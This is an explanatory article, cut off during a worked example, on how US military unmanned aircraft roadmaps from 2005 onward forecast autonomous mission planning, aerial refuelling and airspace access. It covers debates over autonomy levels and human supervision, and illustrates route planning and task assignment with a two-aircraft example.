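# Autonomous mission planning and refuelling in military unmanned aircraft roadmaps, and what they mean for safety

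## What is a military unmanned aircraft roadmap, and what does it mean by autonomy?

A military unmanned aircraft roadmap is a published long-range plan that sets out the capabilities a defence body expects its unmanned aircraft to have, and roughly when. The US Department of Defense and its armed services have issued a series of them over two decades. Together they describe a gradual shift from aircraft that crews fly by radio from the ground to aircraft that manage their own missions, refuel in flight and keep clear of other traffic. Two American programmes are now testing parts of that forecast. The Navy's MQ-25A is an unmanned tanker for aircraft carriers, and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are semi-autonomous unmanned jets intended to fly with crewed fighters.

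The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) is a typical example. It is meant to stimulate planning, and is written for Pentagon officials who draw up long-range strategy, companies that must decide which technology to develop, and other government agencies that might use the results. It addresses which military needs unmanned aircraft could meet, what processors, radio links, airframes and sensors that would take, and when those technologies could be available. It covers 25 years because a generation of aircraft technology typically takes about that long to get from the laboratory into service.

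A roadmap does not commit money, as a budget does. Nor is it a requirement, which is a formal, approved statement that the forces need a certain capability and the normal starting point for a weapons programme. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that its roadmap neither authorises particular aircraft nor ranks requirements, and left that work to the armed services and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military board for such decisions.

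The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) looks further ahead and has a firmer tone. The Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff both signed it, and it is described as "an actionable plan". Yet even its immediate actions are conditional on funding, and it was written without a Capabilities Based Assessment, a formal study that feeds into a requirement, as the plan itself notes. Its ten starting assumptions include that industry will deliver the technology in time and that the milestones fit within the service's budget. The plan doesn't argue for either of these, though a reader would need those arguments to judge whether it is realistic. A date in a roadmap is best read as a forecast of when something could be ready if it is funded.

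### How crews fly these aircraft

The crew of an unmanned aircraft commands and monitors it from a ground control station, through a radio or satellite data link. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force described three ways its pilots flew the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper, its armed surveillance aircraft: by hand, in a semi-autonomous mode that the pilot monitored, or along a preprogrammed route. Within about 100 miles of the launch base, the crew could use a direct radio link. Beyond that, the signals went by satellite, which allowed a crew on another continent to fly the mission. The larger RQ-4 Global Hawk had two ground elements, one for launch and recovery and one for the mission, each with its own pilot.

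The U.S. Air Force estimated that its planned unmanned fleet would need nearly 15,000 staff, of whom about 1,650 would be pilots and far more would maintain the aircraft or analyse sensor data. Planners were interested in multi-aircraft control, in which one operator or crew supervises several unmanned aircraft at once, because it could reduce this need for staff. Much of the roadmaps' early case for automation rests on the same concern.

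The same planners conceded that they could never fully guarantee communications with the aircraft, because equipment fails and enemies interfere, and that an enemy could jam the satellite navigation signals it relied on. When the data link fails, a state operators call lost link, the aircraft follows stored instructions, such as flying home. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense listed automatic return to base among several proven capabilities that the services used too little, and unevenly across aircraft types. Even an aircraft that a pilot normally flies by hand therefore needs some ability to manage itself when the link is lost and nobody can correct a mistake.

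### Refuelling and keeping clear of traffic

In aerial refuelling, one aircraft (the tanker) gives fuel to another (the receiver). There are two methods. With the flying boom, the tanker steers a rigid pipe into a socket on the receiver. With probe and drogue, the tanker trails a hose that ends in a basket (the drogue), and the receiver pushes a probe into it. The tanker therefore does most of the delicate work over the last few feet in the first method, and the receiver does most of it in the second.

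Removing the crew from the tanker is a different problem from removing it from the receiver. An unmanned tanker has to fly a steady, predictable path, run its refuelling equipment and handle trouble behind it with nobody on board to look. An unmanned receiver has to move in close to another aircraft and hold its position in disturbed air until it has its fuel. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. The U.S. Air Force treated them separately in its plan for a family of medium-sized aircraft, which would first be able to receive fuel and could later serve as small tankers.

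"Detect and avoid" means the sensors and software that take over a pilot's duty to see other aircraft and keep clear of them. Older documents call it "sense and avoid". The Office of the Secretary of Defense made it a goal in 2005, with the condition that unmanned aircraft should match the level of safety of comparable crewed ones.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means following decision rules programmed in advance, without moment-to-moment human control, while autonomy means choosing among courses of action to meet a goal, within limits that people have set. The U.S. Air Force made roughly this distinction in 2009. It expected to introduce mainly automation at first, for take-off, landing and transit, and said that this differs from full autonomy because the system "will follow preprogrammed decision logic". It also distinguished automation from flying a stored route, since an automated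 aircraft can change course in response to weather or traffic.

Suppose a thunderstorm lies across the path of a surveillance aircraft. An aircraft that only follows a stored route flies into the storm unless its pilot intervenes. An automated aircraft applies a rule, such as turning when the weather ahead passes a threshold, and then rejoins its route. An autonomous aircraft is given a goal, such as watching a road until noon, and might fly around the storm, wait, refuel earlier than planned or leave the road to a closer aircraft. Such choices are part of mission planning, which means deciding which aircraft does which task, by what route, in what order and with what fuel reserve.

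Mission autonomy software makes these choices, while separate flight control software moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft in the air. The Defense Science Board urged the services to buy autonomy software separately from the aircraft so that they could improve one without replacing the other. The US government now has a standard interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), that lets mission autonomy software from one supplier connect to an aircraft from another. When a controller is too complex to verify fully, engineers can add run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over if the controller is about to exceed safe limits.

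The line between automation and autonomy is less sharp in practice than the definitions suggest, and writers in the field draw it in different places. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes the two carefully, but a few pages earlier it credits the Wasp III, a hand-launched aircraft with a range of three miles, with "autonomous navigation" because it can fly by satellite positioning. The Defense Science Board largely dropped the distinction and called a capability autonomous whenever people delegate it to the machine, whether the resulting action is automatic or self-governing within programmed boundaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) read the Board's call for more autonomy as something more modest than the word suggests, a call to automate particular functions within set limits.

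Other definitions are stricter. Jason Stack, who managed the autonomy portfolio at the US Office of Naval Research, reserved the word for systems that adapt to an environment nobody could specify in advance, or that must adapt faster than people can. Stack (2019), in *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, treated learning from experience as optional for an autonomous system. The Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, defines autonomy as adaptive self-direction in its briefing *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), and takes this to imply some machine learning.

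An automatic landing system is thus autonomous by the Board's definition but clearly not by the think tank's. All software follows logic that somebody wrote or trained, so it seems most sensible to treat the difference as one of degree, based on how much the designers left for the aircraft to decide in flight rather than working it out beforehand. A promise of "autonomy" in a roadmap means very little until the reader knows which function it refers to.

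### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a "human in the loop" acts only after a person approves the action, while a system with a "human on the loop" acts by itself as a person monitors it and can override it. For example, an unmanned aircraft waiting to refuel behind a tanker would stay in position until a human in the loop approved the move to contact. With a human on the loop, it would move in by itself while the operator watched and could order it to back away.

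The U.S. Air Force expected people to shift from the first role to the second as computers became faster. Commanders would set how much autonomy an aircraft had for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for the people under them. The person monitoring the aircraft could still override it at any moment. But the Air Force also expected decision cycles to take only microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. No one can veto a decision that quickly, so the supervisor could at best stop what the aircraft did next.

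Supervision also needs a working data link, which is why the planners listed robust and redundant command and control among their assumptions. If the link fails during the approach to the tanker, the operator can no longer supervise the aircraft, even if the system is officially described as having a human on the loop.

### The ten-level scale and the case against it

Early roadmaps charted progress towards autonomy on a ten-step scale of Autonomous Control Levels (ACL). One volume from the Office of the Secretary of Defense calls them "Autonomous Control Levels" in its list of abbreviations and "Autonomous Capability Levels" above a chart. At level 1, a person guides the aircraft remotely. Levels 2 to 4 add abilities of a single aircraft, such as diagnosing its own faults, adapting to them and replanning its route on board. Levels 5 and above describe groups of aircraft, which first coordinate,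 then pursue shared goals, and at level 10 form a fully autonomous swarm.

The scale therefore combines two different measures, how much an aircraft does without help and how many aircraft work together. A lone tanker that planned its sortie, flew it and landed without help would have no obvious place in the upper half of the scale.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and judged them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive. One objection was that an aircraft does many things at once and people delegate them separately. It may hold its course unaided while an operator points the camera and a commander approves every change of task. The aircraft is then at several levels at once, which a single label for the whole aircraft and mission hides.

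The task force also thought that developers had misunderstood the origin of the idea. It traced most of the scales back to work that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did for NASA, the US space agency. Sheridan's levels described how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. Later authors treated the levels as development milestones, each supposedly harder to build than the last.

The most serious criticism of autonomy levels is practical. According to the Defense Science Board, a programme that aims for a level builds functions for the computer and neglects what the person and the computer need to work together when something unexpected happens. The resulting system is brittle, performing well in foreseen cases and badly in others, and the services then add staff to fill the gaps. This is plausible, but levels can hardly be the only cause, since the same task force attributed much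 of the extra staffing to the rush to get unmanned systems into war zones before the forces had worked out how to use them or trained for it.

The task force proposed that designers state explicitly who decides what in each phase of the mission, instead of using levels of autonomy. It distinguished three roles: the operator of the aircraft and its sensors, the team leader who plans and replans, and the mission commander. The table below shows how this could look for a surveillance flight with one refuelling stop, with the first two roles combined for simplicity. The entries are illustrative and do not come from the Board.

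| Phase | The aircraft settles | The operator settles | The commander settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Height, speed, small detours round weather | Whether to accept a new route | Which area to watch |
| Refuelling | How to hold position behind the tanker | Whether to move in to contact | Which aircraft takes fuel first |
| On station | The pattern it flies | Where the sensors point | Whether to change the task |
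| Lost link | The turn for home along a stored route | Nothing | Whether to send a replacement |

A single number would be a misleading summary of the table because, as the last row shows, the same aircraft has a completely different allocation when the link fails.

The Defense Science Board also wanted designers to examine trade-offs, such as that between an optimal plan and a resilient one. A plan that brings the receiving aircraft to the tanker with almost no spare fuel is the most efficient available if the tanker is on time, but dangerous if the tanker is not on time.

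The criticism had some influence. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on the Pentagon's autonomy research, opened with the Board's definition and framework. Caton, in a paper on autonomous weapons, similarly argued that policy should stop treating autonomy as a fixed property of a system and treat it as a function that varies with context and mission. Stack went further and advised against quantifying autonomy at all, because it has too many dimensions for one scale. For example, if one aircraft can land by itself but cannot replan its route, and another can replan but needs a pilot to land, neither is clearly more autonomous. Stack also asked when anyone had last used a "level of autonomy" to describe a human's role.

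Levels of autonomy nevertheless returned in 2022, when the Mitchell Institute called for a new Air Force framework that would link them to types of unmanned aircraft. It pointed out that the Pentagon's existing categories for unmanned aircraft leave autonomy out, and that the civilian levels from the National Institute of Standards and Technology are not specific to aircraft. The Board's argument seems stronger for design, but people who compare programmes or explain them to a budget committee want a short label, which a table of who decides what in each phase does not provide.

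## What do the roadmaps promise, and by when?

In 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected fully automated aerial refuelling to be ready for service between 2010 and 2015. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force placed automatic air refuelling in the last phase of its own plan, between fiscal years 2025 and 2047 (fiscal 2025 began in October 2024). The two forecasts are about nine years apart at their closest and 37 at their widest. Part of the gap is probably because the Office was estimating when a technology would be available, while the Air Force was setting out a sequence of steps in which later ones depended on earlier ones.

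### How the Pentagon arrived at its dates in 2005

The Office of the Secretary of Defense began with the shortfalls that senior commanders had reported. It matched each shortfall to a technology, then used trends in that technology to estimate a five-year window in which the services could first field it. It then compared those windows with the timetable of planned aircraft to see which capability might suit which programme.

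In the roadmap's worked example, spotting sea mines in the surf from live video would take a processing speed of about 1.8 terahertz, which planners expected to be available between 2015 and 2020. The Navy planned to introduce its version of the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS), a jet meant for heavily defended areas, in the same period. Mine detection would therefore be a reasonable requirement for that aircraft, if the Navy wanted it. The Pentagon ended J-UCAS as a joint programme in 2006, nine years before the forecast period began.

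The same list includes automated refuelling under endurance, alongside an engine that burns heavy fuel (2005–10) and a 40% increase in time on station for the same fuel load (2015–20). The Office did not explain how much "fully automated" covered, or whether it meant the tanker or the receiver. The receiver seems more likely, since the aim was to keep surveillance aircraft in the air for longer.

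The Office discussed unmanned tankers separately, as one of the missions that unmanned aircraft might take over from crewed ones. It grouped them with communications relays, signals collectors, maritime patrol aircraft and airlifters, all of which need to carry heavy loads and stay airborne for more than 24 hours. It noted that a tanker's long orbits at the edge of the fighting resemble those of an aircraft collecting signals, but with the added difficulty that crewed aircraft would have to refuel from a tanker with nobody on board. Planners named programmes that might lead to unmanned aircraft for relays, signals collection and maritime patrol, but none for tankers.

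The Office gave no date for mission planning, but it did estimate when computers could match the human brain's capacity, which it put at 100 trillion instructions per second and 100 million megabytes of memory. It judged that supercomputers were within a factor of ten of this and could match it by about 2015. A computer that powerful and small enough to fly would follow between 2025 and 2030 and cost roughly $10,000. The document also forecast that a combat aircraft would acquire a fighter pilot's training through a download lasting seconds.

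This forecast uses progress in hardware as a proxy for progress in machine judgement, as the planners partly acknowledged. They wrote that nobody knew how many lines of code amount to thinking, and that software was generally worse than people at recognising patterns. They advised the Pentagon to leave processors to the commercial market and spend its own research money on radiation-tolerant components and algorithms. A self-planning aircraft depends mostly on algorithms, and their progress was much harder to extrapolate than hardware progress.

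The Office had a more modest goal for airspace. It wanted "file and fly", meaning that an unmanned aircraft could submit a flight plan and take off much as a crewed one does. Since 2003 the Global Hawk had held a national certificate that let it fly outside restricted areas in the United States, but only with five days' notice to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator. The Office set no year for achieving "file and fly", or for its goal of unmanned aircraft that avoid other aircraft by themselves.

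The tone is confident throughout. Planners wrote that people would soon stop looking for missions to give unmanned aircraft and instead ask, "Why are we still doing this mission with a human?" But they deferred air-to-air combat and airlift until autonomy improved.

### The 2007 roadmap

The *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* combined the Department of Defense's plans for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels for the first time. Demand had grown quickly. Coalition unmanned aircraft had flown just over 100,000 hours in Afghanistan and Iraq by September 2004 and almost 400,000 by October 2006, even though the later count left out hand-launched aircraft.

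The war also shaped the priorities. The Department of Defense named four urgent needs: reconnaissance, identifying and marking targets, finding mines and roadside bombs, and detecting chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. Refuelling was not among them. The department's six broad goals covered cooperation between the services, common controls and data links, standards for operating alongside crewed systems, secure control of weapons, faster testing and lower cost. Collision avoidance, which the Office listed in its headline goals in 2005, now appeared further down, among the technology objectives.

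None of the six goals had a measure of success. The Department expected to add methods, metrics and assignments in later editions, and planned to publish the next one in January 2009. The Air Force's list of references dates that edition 6 April 2009, a short delay even though the Pentagon had full control over its delivery.

The table sets these two roadmaps beside the Air Force's Flight Plan of May 2009, which has much the fullest timetable of the three.

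| Plan | Mission planning | Refuelling | Airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005 | Airborne computer with human speed and memory: 2025–30 | Fully automated refuelling: 2010–15. Unmanned tankers as a future mission | Aircraft that see and avoid others by themselves: no date |
| Department of Defense, 2007 | Common controls and data links: no date in the goals | Not among the four urgent needs | Standards for operating with crewed systems: no date in the goals |
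| U.S. Air Force, 2009: steps up to fiscal 2015 | One pilot for up to four aircraft on quiet tasks: 2010 | No step | Demonstration of sense and avoid: April–June 2010 |
| U.S. Air Force, 2009: fiscal 2015–25 | Formations with crewed aircraft; automated tasking of several aircraft | First of a new medium family by 2020; a later version may receive fuel | Full access worldwide |
| U.S. Air Force, 2009: fiscal 2025–47 | Swarms under one person's direction; complex decisions on board | Automatic refuelling; small tanker around 2030; large tanker, no date | No further step |

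### The Air Force's two families of aircraft

The U.S. Air Force's refuelling promises cover two planned families of aircraft, one medium and fighter-sized, the other large and tanker-sized. Each family would go through three versions between 2020 and 2047.

The first medium version would take off, land and fly to its station automatically, so operators would direct it on the way without having to control it. The second would add more roles, from attacking air defences to evacuating the wounded, and one pilot could command several of them as a swarm. Those roles include receiving fuel in flight, but only as something the second version "may" do. The third version would take on most missions, including air and missile defence.

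The small tanker is a separate item, a refuelling configuration of the medium aircraft that the Air Force expected around 2030. The planners justified it more by cost than by any expected advance in refuelling. They wanted one airframe that could be sent everywhere and fitted with different modules for different jobs, including carrying fuel for other aircraft. Using one airframe would simplify spare parts, maintenance and training. A module is a sensible way to carry fuel, but it does not help bring two aircraft together safely, and the planners did not explain how the medium tanker would do so.

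The large family follows the same pattern. Its first version would watch the ground with radar and collect signals. The second could carry interchangeable payloads, including fuel tanks, cargo pallets and jamming equipment. The third would take over air refuelling, airlift, strategic attack and humanitarian relief. The Air Force proposed to begin with predictable flights, such as large cargo deliveries, and build up from there. It also imagined a large unmanned aircraft flying with crewed ones and refuelling them.

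The Flight Plan places automatic air refuelling, the enabling technology, in the 2025–47 phase. If the medium receiver came into service soon after 2020, either a remote pilot would have to fly it up to the tanker or it would have to wait for the automation. The Flight Plan does not specify which, and both fit the timetable because the second version has no date of its own.

In that last phase the Air Force listed automatic refuelling beside automated maintenance, hypersonic flight, swarming and automatic target engagement, and presented the group as a path to full autonomy. These problems have little in common. Refuelling means closing a measured distance to a friendly aircraft that expects the contact, while target engagement means deciding what something is and whether it is lawful to attack it. Putting them in one phase could delay refuelling while officials argue about weapons. It could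 also hasten automatic target engagement, if people took a run of successful refuellings as evidence that the software was ready to choose targets. The Defense Science Board later objected that levels of autonomy hide separate decisions under one label, and that objection applies equally to phases.

The MQ-X, the Air Force's planned successor to the Reaper, was supposed to lead into the family of medium-sized unmanned aircraft. Planners noted that its analysis was already behind schedule, but saw some benefit in the delay because a later aircraft could include more of the new features. The Air Force dropped the MQ-X in 2012.

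### Airspace and the missing standard

The Air Force planned to demonstrate an airborne sense-and-avoid system on a Reaper-class aircraft between April and June 2010, if it could find the money. It also planned to have unmanned aircraft flying freely among other traffic between fiscal 2015 and 2025.

Its own account explains why that was optimistic. Crewed aviation relies in the end on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, but nobody had defined the minimum distance at which a pilot must detect another aircraft, the minimum field of view, the required rate of scanning or the acceptable level of risk. Laboratories were developing equipment that the regulator could not approve because there was no standard for it to meet, and the modelling needed to make a safety case was only just beginning.

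The planners attributed part of the delay to pressure on the FAA from other airspace users, and proposed a public affairs campaign to reassure them. That may have been fair, but it means the date depended on a civil regulator and private pilots over whom the Air Force had no authority. The problem also arose abroad. The military could set aside airspace at will over Iraq and Afghanistan, but other countries the aircraft had to cross might insist on their own approvals and see no reason to hurry.

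### Why planners wanted aircraft to manage themselves

The most immediate reason was a shortage of people. In 2009 the Air Force was about 100 pilots short for its medium and large unmanned aircraft, and needed to expand to more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. The number of Predator patrols had grown by more than 520% since the start of the "war on terror". Most staff served only one tour with unmanned aircraft, so they gained no more than three years' experience.

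Multi-aircraft control offered the quickest way to reduce the number of operators needed. An aircraft can spend several hours a day travelling between its base and the area it watches, and each one needed its own pilot throughout. With new software in the ground control station, one pilot and four sensor operators could handle up to four aircraft during quiet periods. The Air Force hoped to have this on its newest stations by September 2010, and estimated that it would cut the operators needed for transit by up to 40%. If four aircraft otherwise need a pilot and a sensor operator each, the crew falls from eight people to five, or by 37.5%, which may well be the basis for the estimate.

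The saving is smaller as a share of the whole workforce. Pilots and sensor operators accounted for about 3,100 of the roughly 15,000 planned posts. Even if the 40% applied to every hour of flight, it would remove only about 1,200 posts, or 8% of the total. Nearly 11,000 posts were for maintainers and intelligence analysts, and more flying would give the analysts more video to watch. The Air Force was exploring ways to automate their work as well. By the final phase, it expected spending on people to shift from operations, maintenance and training to design and development. New tactics would then reach the aircraft as software, and some of the skill would move from flight-line crews to engineers in development offices.

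Data links were another weakness. The Predator and Reaper used unencrypted links that an enemy could exploit, and the Air Force hoped to protect them by fiscal 2014 if funding allowed. Capacity was also short. The 81 patrols the Air Force planned for fiscal 2016 would need almost 1.3 gigahertz of satellite bandwidth in total, and just over half of them would still depend on commercial satellites, at a cost of about $27.5 million a year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had already reported in 2005 that one ground system could often control several aircraft in principle but only one in practice, because there were too few radio frequencies. It also reported that friendly transmissions broke the links more often than hostile ones did.

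An aircraft that flies itself and interprets its own sensor data has less to send. The Air Force expected that only one aircraft in a formation would need the communications link during some parts of the flight. But it also called assured communication an important step towards full autonomy. A person on the ground is supposed to be able to step in, so the link still has to work when that person wants to stop the aircraft.

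The Air Force argued for speed because it expected adversaries to automate their own unmanned aircraft, and thought that countering them would require machines that perceive and act with little human input. It compared such a machine to a chess master facing merely proficient players. This is a persuasive argument for automating the last seconds of air defence, but it has little bearing on refuelling or on planning a twelve-hour patrol, where a person usually has minutes to decide.

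Endurance is the reason most directly connected to refuelling. The Flight Plan lists endurance of 22 hours for the Predator, 18 for the Reaper and up to 28 for the Global Hawk. Crews on the ground can change shifts, so fuel, rather than pilot fatigue, now limits the length of a flight. Each extra hour over the target also reduces the share of the flight spent travelling there and back. Refuelling would extend the time over the target further, though the Air Force did not compare it with sending a second aircraft.

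In 2005, the Office of the Secretary of Defense also argued that software could reduce aircraft losses. It attributed 70% of non-combat losses to human error and observed that decades of better training and procedures had barely changed the proportion. It argued that software behaves the same way whenever circumstances are the same, and that engineers can correct the program after each accident. Because the whole fleet would keep each correction permanently, the Office argued, losses from human error might eventually fall close to zero.

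This is partly true, but the circumstances of one flight rarely recur exactly in another, and the Office itself conceded that software introduces its own errors. The property it praised is also a risk, because a mistake in shared software is present in every aircraft that runs it, whereas a pilot's bad habit endangers one aircraft at a time.

### The conditions the Air Force attached to autonomy

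The U.S. Air Force made full autonomy, the final phase of its roadmap, depend on legal and policy decisions, on trust, and on commanders keeping the power to immediately override the aircraft or change its level of autonomy.

The legal condition mainly concerns weapons. The Air Force wrote that before machines could make lethal decisions, political and military leaders would have to settle whether it is appropriate for machines to have this ability, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who is responsible for mistakes. It wanted those discussions to happen in the near term, so that they would guide the technology's development rather than follow it. It was particularly uneasy about nuclear strike, which it thought might become technically feasible for an unmanned aircraft before anyone had developed the safeguards.

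But questions of responsibility also arise when no weapons are involved. Suppose an unmanned tanker plans its own orbit, moves to avoid a storm and leaves a receiving aircraft without enough fuel to get home. It isn't obvious whether the fault lies with the commander who set the task, the operator who was monitoring four aircraft, or the company that wrote the planning software. The Air Force's four questions are worth asking here too, but its plan applies them only to lethal decisions.

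The Air Force plan requires unmanned aircraft to earn a level of trust "approaching that of humans charged with executing missions". The Air Force expected trust to grow in increments, with people watching each stage, but the plan gives no test or failure rate for judging whether an aircraft has earned it. The Air Force also wanted targeting systems that could learn, and thought that members of a swarm might pick up tactics from each other's experience. Such systems would keep changing after people had decided to trust them. An incremental approach therefore needs some way to answer the hard question of whether earlier evidence still counts after each change.

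The override condition is the firmest of the three because the Air Force said that commanders "must" retain control over the level of autonomy. However, that control depends on the quality of the data link.

The planners also prepared for the possibility that the final phase would never be approved. They recommended developing crewed and unmanned aircraft together, including some that could fly with or without a pilot. The Air Force would then still be able to reach strategic targets if an enemy cut the data links or political leaders refused to authorise autonomous strikes.

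The demonstrations due by 2010 also depended on funding, for which they were competing with programmes already under way and with commanders who wanted more patrols immediately. The planners also thought the Pentagon's way of buying aircraft was slowing progress on autonomy. Each manufacturer owned its control system and had little incentive to improve it beyond what the contract required. The planners proposed standard interfaces so that other companies could supply better components. The A-GRA standard for mission autonomy software now has the same aim.

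### From capabilities to fleet numbers

The Air Force had described the Flight Plan, which was meant to run to 2047, as a living document. In February 2014, less than five years after publishing it, the Air Force replaced it with the *RPA Vector*. RPA stands for "remotely piloted aircraft", a term that, unlike "unmanned aircraft", mentions the pilot.

The Pentagon meanwhile continued its joint series with roadmaps in 2011, 2013 and 2017, and the Navy issued its own in 2018. The 2017 joint roadmap was organised around interoperability, autonomy, network security and human-machine collaboration. Network security now had the same standing as autonomy, and planners who had once drawn a path to "full autonomy" were writing about people and machines working together. The Defense Science Board had argued for something similar in 2012, but difficulties with data links and staffing probably influenced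 this change at least as much as the Board's advice.

The current Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is recognisably a descendant of the "loyal wingman" that the Air Force described in its 2009 Flight Plan. This unmanned aircraft would accompany crewed ones, scout ahead, attack air defences, carry extra weapons for the other aircraft to use, and defend itself well enough to survive in dangerous airspace. The simplest form was due with the first medium aircraft, around 2020. The Flight Plan distinguished the wingman from a swarm, in which the unmanned aircraft would decide among themselves which of them should answer each request. Mission planning is less demanding for a wingman because it has a crewed aircraft beside it and a person close by to give it tasks.

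The Air Force now sets its goals mainly as numbers of aircraft. It aims for a fleet of at least 1,000 CCA, and in autumn 2026 it announced a goal of 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. That date is early in the period for which earlier roadmaps forecast full autonomy.

A target number of jets is easier to check than anything in the older roadmaps, because anyone with access to the fleet can count them, but it is less informative about what the aircraft will do. Five hundred jets would meet the goal whether they follow a crewed leader and need permission for every change of task or plan the whole mission themselves. These two kinds of jet would place very different demands on their supervisors and require very different evidence before they fly.

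## How would an unmanned aircraft plan its own mission?

People still plan the missions of most unmanned aircraft in service. Before take-off, the crew loads a route, which is a list of points with a height and speed for each, and adds branches, which are stored instructions that each cover one kind of trouble. The crew can redirect the aircraft while the data link works, so the branches matter most when the link fails or there is no time to consult the crew.

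A typical lost-link branch starts once the link has been silent for a set time. The aircraft climbs to a height the crew chose beforehand, which keeps it above the hills and improves its chances of regaining the signal. It then flies to a holding point. If the link hasn't returned after a set number of minutes, the aircraft flies home by a route that avoids towns and busy airspace.

An engine-failure branch needs a landing place within gliding distance, so the chosen place changes along the route. From a height of five kilometres in still air, an aircraft that glides 12 kilometres for each kilometre it descends can reach a field 60 kilometres away. Planners split the route into stretches and give each stretch its own field. A diversion branch specifies another airfield in case the home runway closes, and it works only if the aircraft still has enough fuel to get there.

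People can read every branch before the flight, which is a major advantage, but branches only cover problems that somebody foresaw. A route of 20 legs with three kinds of trouble may need 60 stored responses, and more if two things go wrong together. Branches also go out of date. If a crew sends the aircraft to the far side of a mountain range without updating the lost-link route, and the link then fails, the aircraft will fly home along a route planned for a different starting point. Autonomous planning software would work out a new route from the aircraft's current position.

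### The planning problem

Engineers usually split mission planning into layers. Task assignment determines which aircraft does what. Route planning finds each aircraft a way around mountains, closed airspace and missile batteries. Path planning turns that route into a line the aircraft can physically fly. A jet moving at 200 metres per second in a 45-degree bank turns in a circle about four kilometres in radius, so it can't follow a right-angled corner on a map.

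The layers depend on each other. Choosing which aircraft should take a task requires knowing how far each would have to fly, and a route that looks short on the map may include a turn that the aircraft cannot make. A common compromise is to estimate the routes roughly, assign tasks using those estimates, and then refine only the routes the plan uses.

In its formal version, the planner chooses a route *r* for each aircraft so as to minimise the total, over all aircraft, of

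fuel(*r*) + *w* × risk(*r*)

subject to four limits:

- every task appears on exactly one route;
- an aircraft reaches each task between its earliest and latest permitted times;
- each aircraft lands with at least the reserve, so that starting fuel − fuel(*r*) ≥ reserve;
- risk(*r*) stays below a ceiling for each aircraft.

The weight *w* is how much extra fuel people are willing to burn to avoid a given amount of danger. No algorithm can supply that number, because it depends on what the aircraft is worth and how badly the commander wants the task done. Whether designers treat something as a cost or as a limit also matters a great deal, because a planner will accept a higher cost whenever the saving elsewhere is large enough. If a fuel reserve appears only as a cost, the software will sometimes use it.

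### Finding a route

Route planners usually lay a network of points over the map and give each link between neighbouring points a penalty. Many use an algorithm based on one that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The program lists the points it has reached, with the lowest total penalty found so far for reaching each. It takes the unprocessed point with the lowest total, checks its neighbours, and records any better route to them. It repeats this step until the destination is the unprocessed point with the lowest total. The search can then stop, since any other route would have a total at least as high.

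A later variant called A* adds an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the destination, so the search spends less time on points in the wrong direction. It still finds the lowest-cost route as long as the estimate is never too high.

The planner has to convert the risk on each leg into a length, because these algorithms add lengths, while the chances of surviving successive legs multiply. An aircraft with a 2% chance of loss on one leg and a 3% chance on the next survives both with a probability of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%. If the planner gives each leg a length of −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of loss, the lengths add up correctly and the shortest route is also the safest. This assumes that the risks on different legs are independent, which is doubtful when the same radar watches both. The probabilities are also guesses from intelligence reports,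 and a precise search doesn't make them more accurate.

A fuel limit makes the search harder because the safest way to reach a point may use so much fuel that the aircraft cannot continue. The program therefore has to store several ways of reaching each point instead of only the safest one.

### A worked example

Suppose two identical aircraft, A and B, share a base and have three tasks: photograph a bridge, photograph a port and watch a road. Each photograph takes 10 minutes, and watching the road takes 30. Each aircraft carries fuel for 210 minutes and must land with 30 minutes' worth left, so its planned flight can last at most 180 minutes.

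The flying times from the base are 40 minutes to the bridge, 50 to the road and 45 to the port. It takes 30 minutes to fly between the bridge and the road, 40 between the road and the port, and 70 between the bridge and the port. To keep the example simple, the only aim is to minimise total flying time.

There are only four ways to divide the tasks, because the aircraft are interchangeable. The table gives the shortest order for each.

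| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Total minutes | Keeps the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, road, port: 205 | Stays at base | 205 | No: A lands with 5 minutes of fuel |
| Bridge, road: 160 | Port: 100 | 260 | Yes |
| Bridge: 90 | Road, port: 175 | 265 | Yes |
| Bridge, port: 175 | Road: 130 | 305 | Yes |

Sending one aircraft to do everything would take by far the least total time, and only the reserve requirement rules it out. The best permitted plan assigns the bridge and the road to A and the port to B, for a total of 260 minutes.

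A person can solve this on paper, but the problem grows quickly. Four aircraft can share out and order 10 tasks in just over a billion ways, and 15 tasks in about a million times as many. Some programs find the best plan by proving that whole groups of plans cannot beat the best one found so far. Others take shortcuts, such as an auction in which each task goes to the aircraft that needs the least extra time or fuel to add it.

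In the example, A wins the bridge with a bid of 90 minutes. It also wins the road, because its bid of another 70 minutes is the lowest remaining. A has no room left for the port, so B takes it with a bid of 100 minutes. This auction produces the best plan without comparing every possible plan.

#### Closing a corridor

Now suppose that, before take-off, a missile battery appears beside the corridor between the bridge and the road, and the detour lengthens that leg from 30 minutes to 65. A would need 195 minutes for both tasks, which is over the limit. The best plan is now for A to photograph the bridge and B to do the road and the port, for a total of 265 minutes.

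The auction does much worse this time. A wins the bridge as before but can't add the road, so the next lowest bid is A's offer of 85 minutes for the port. B then has to take the road at 130 minutes, which brings the total to 305. Each step accepted the lowest bid available, but the auction could not reassign the port later.

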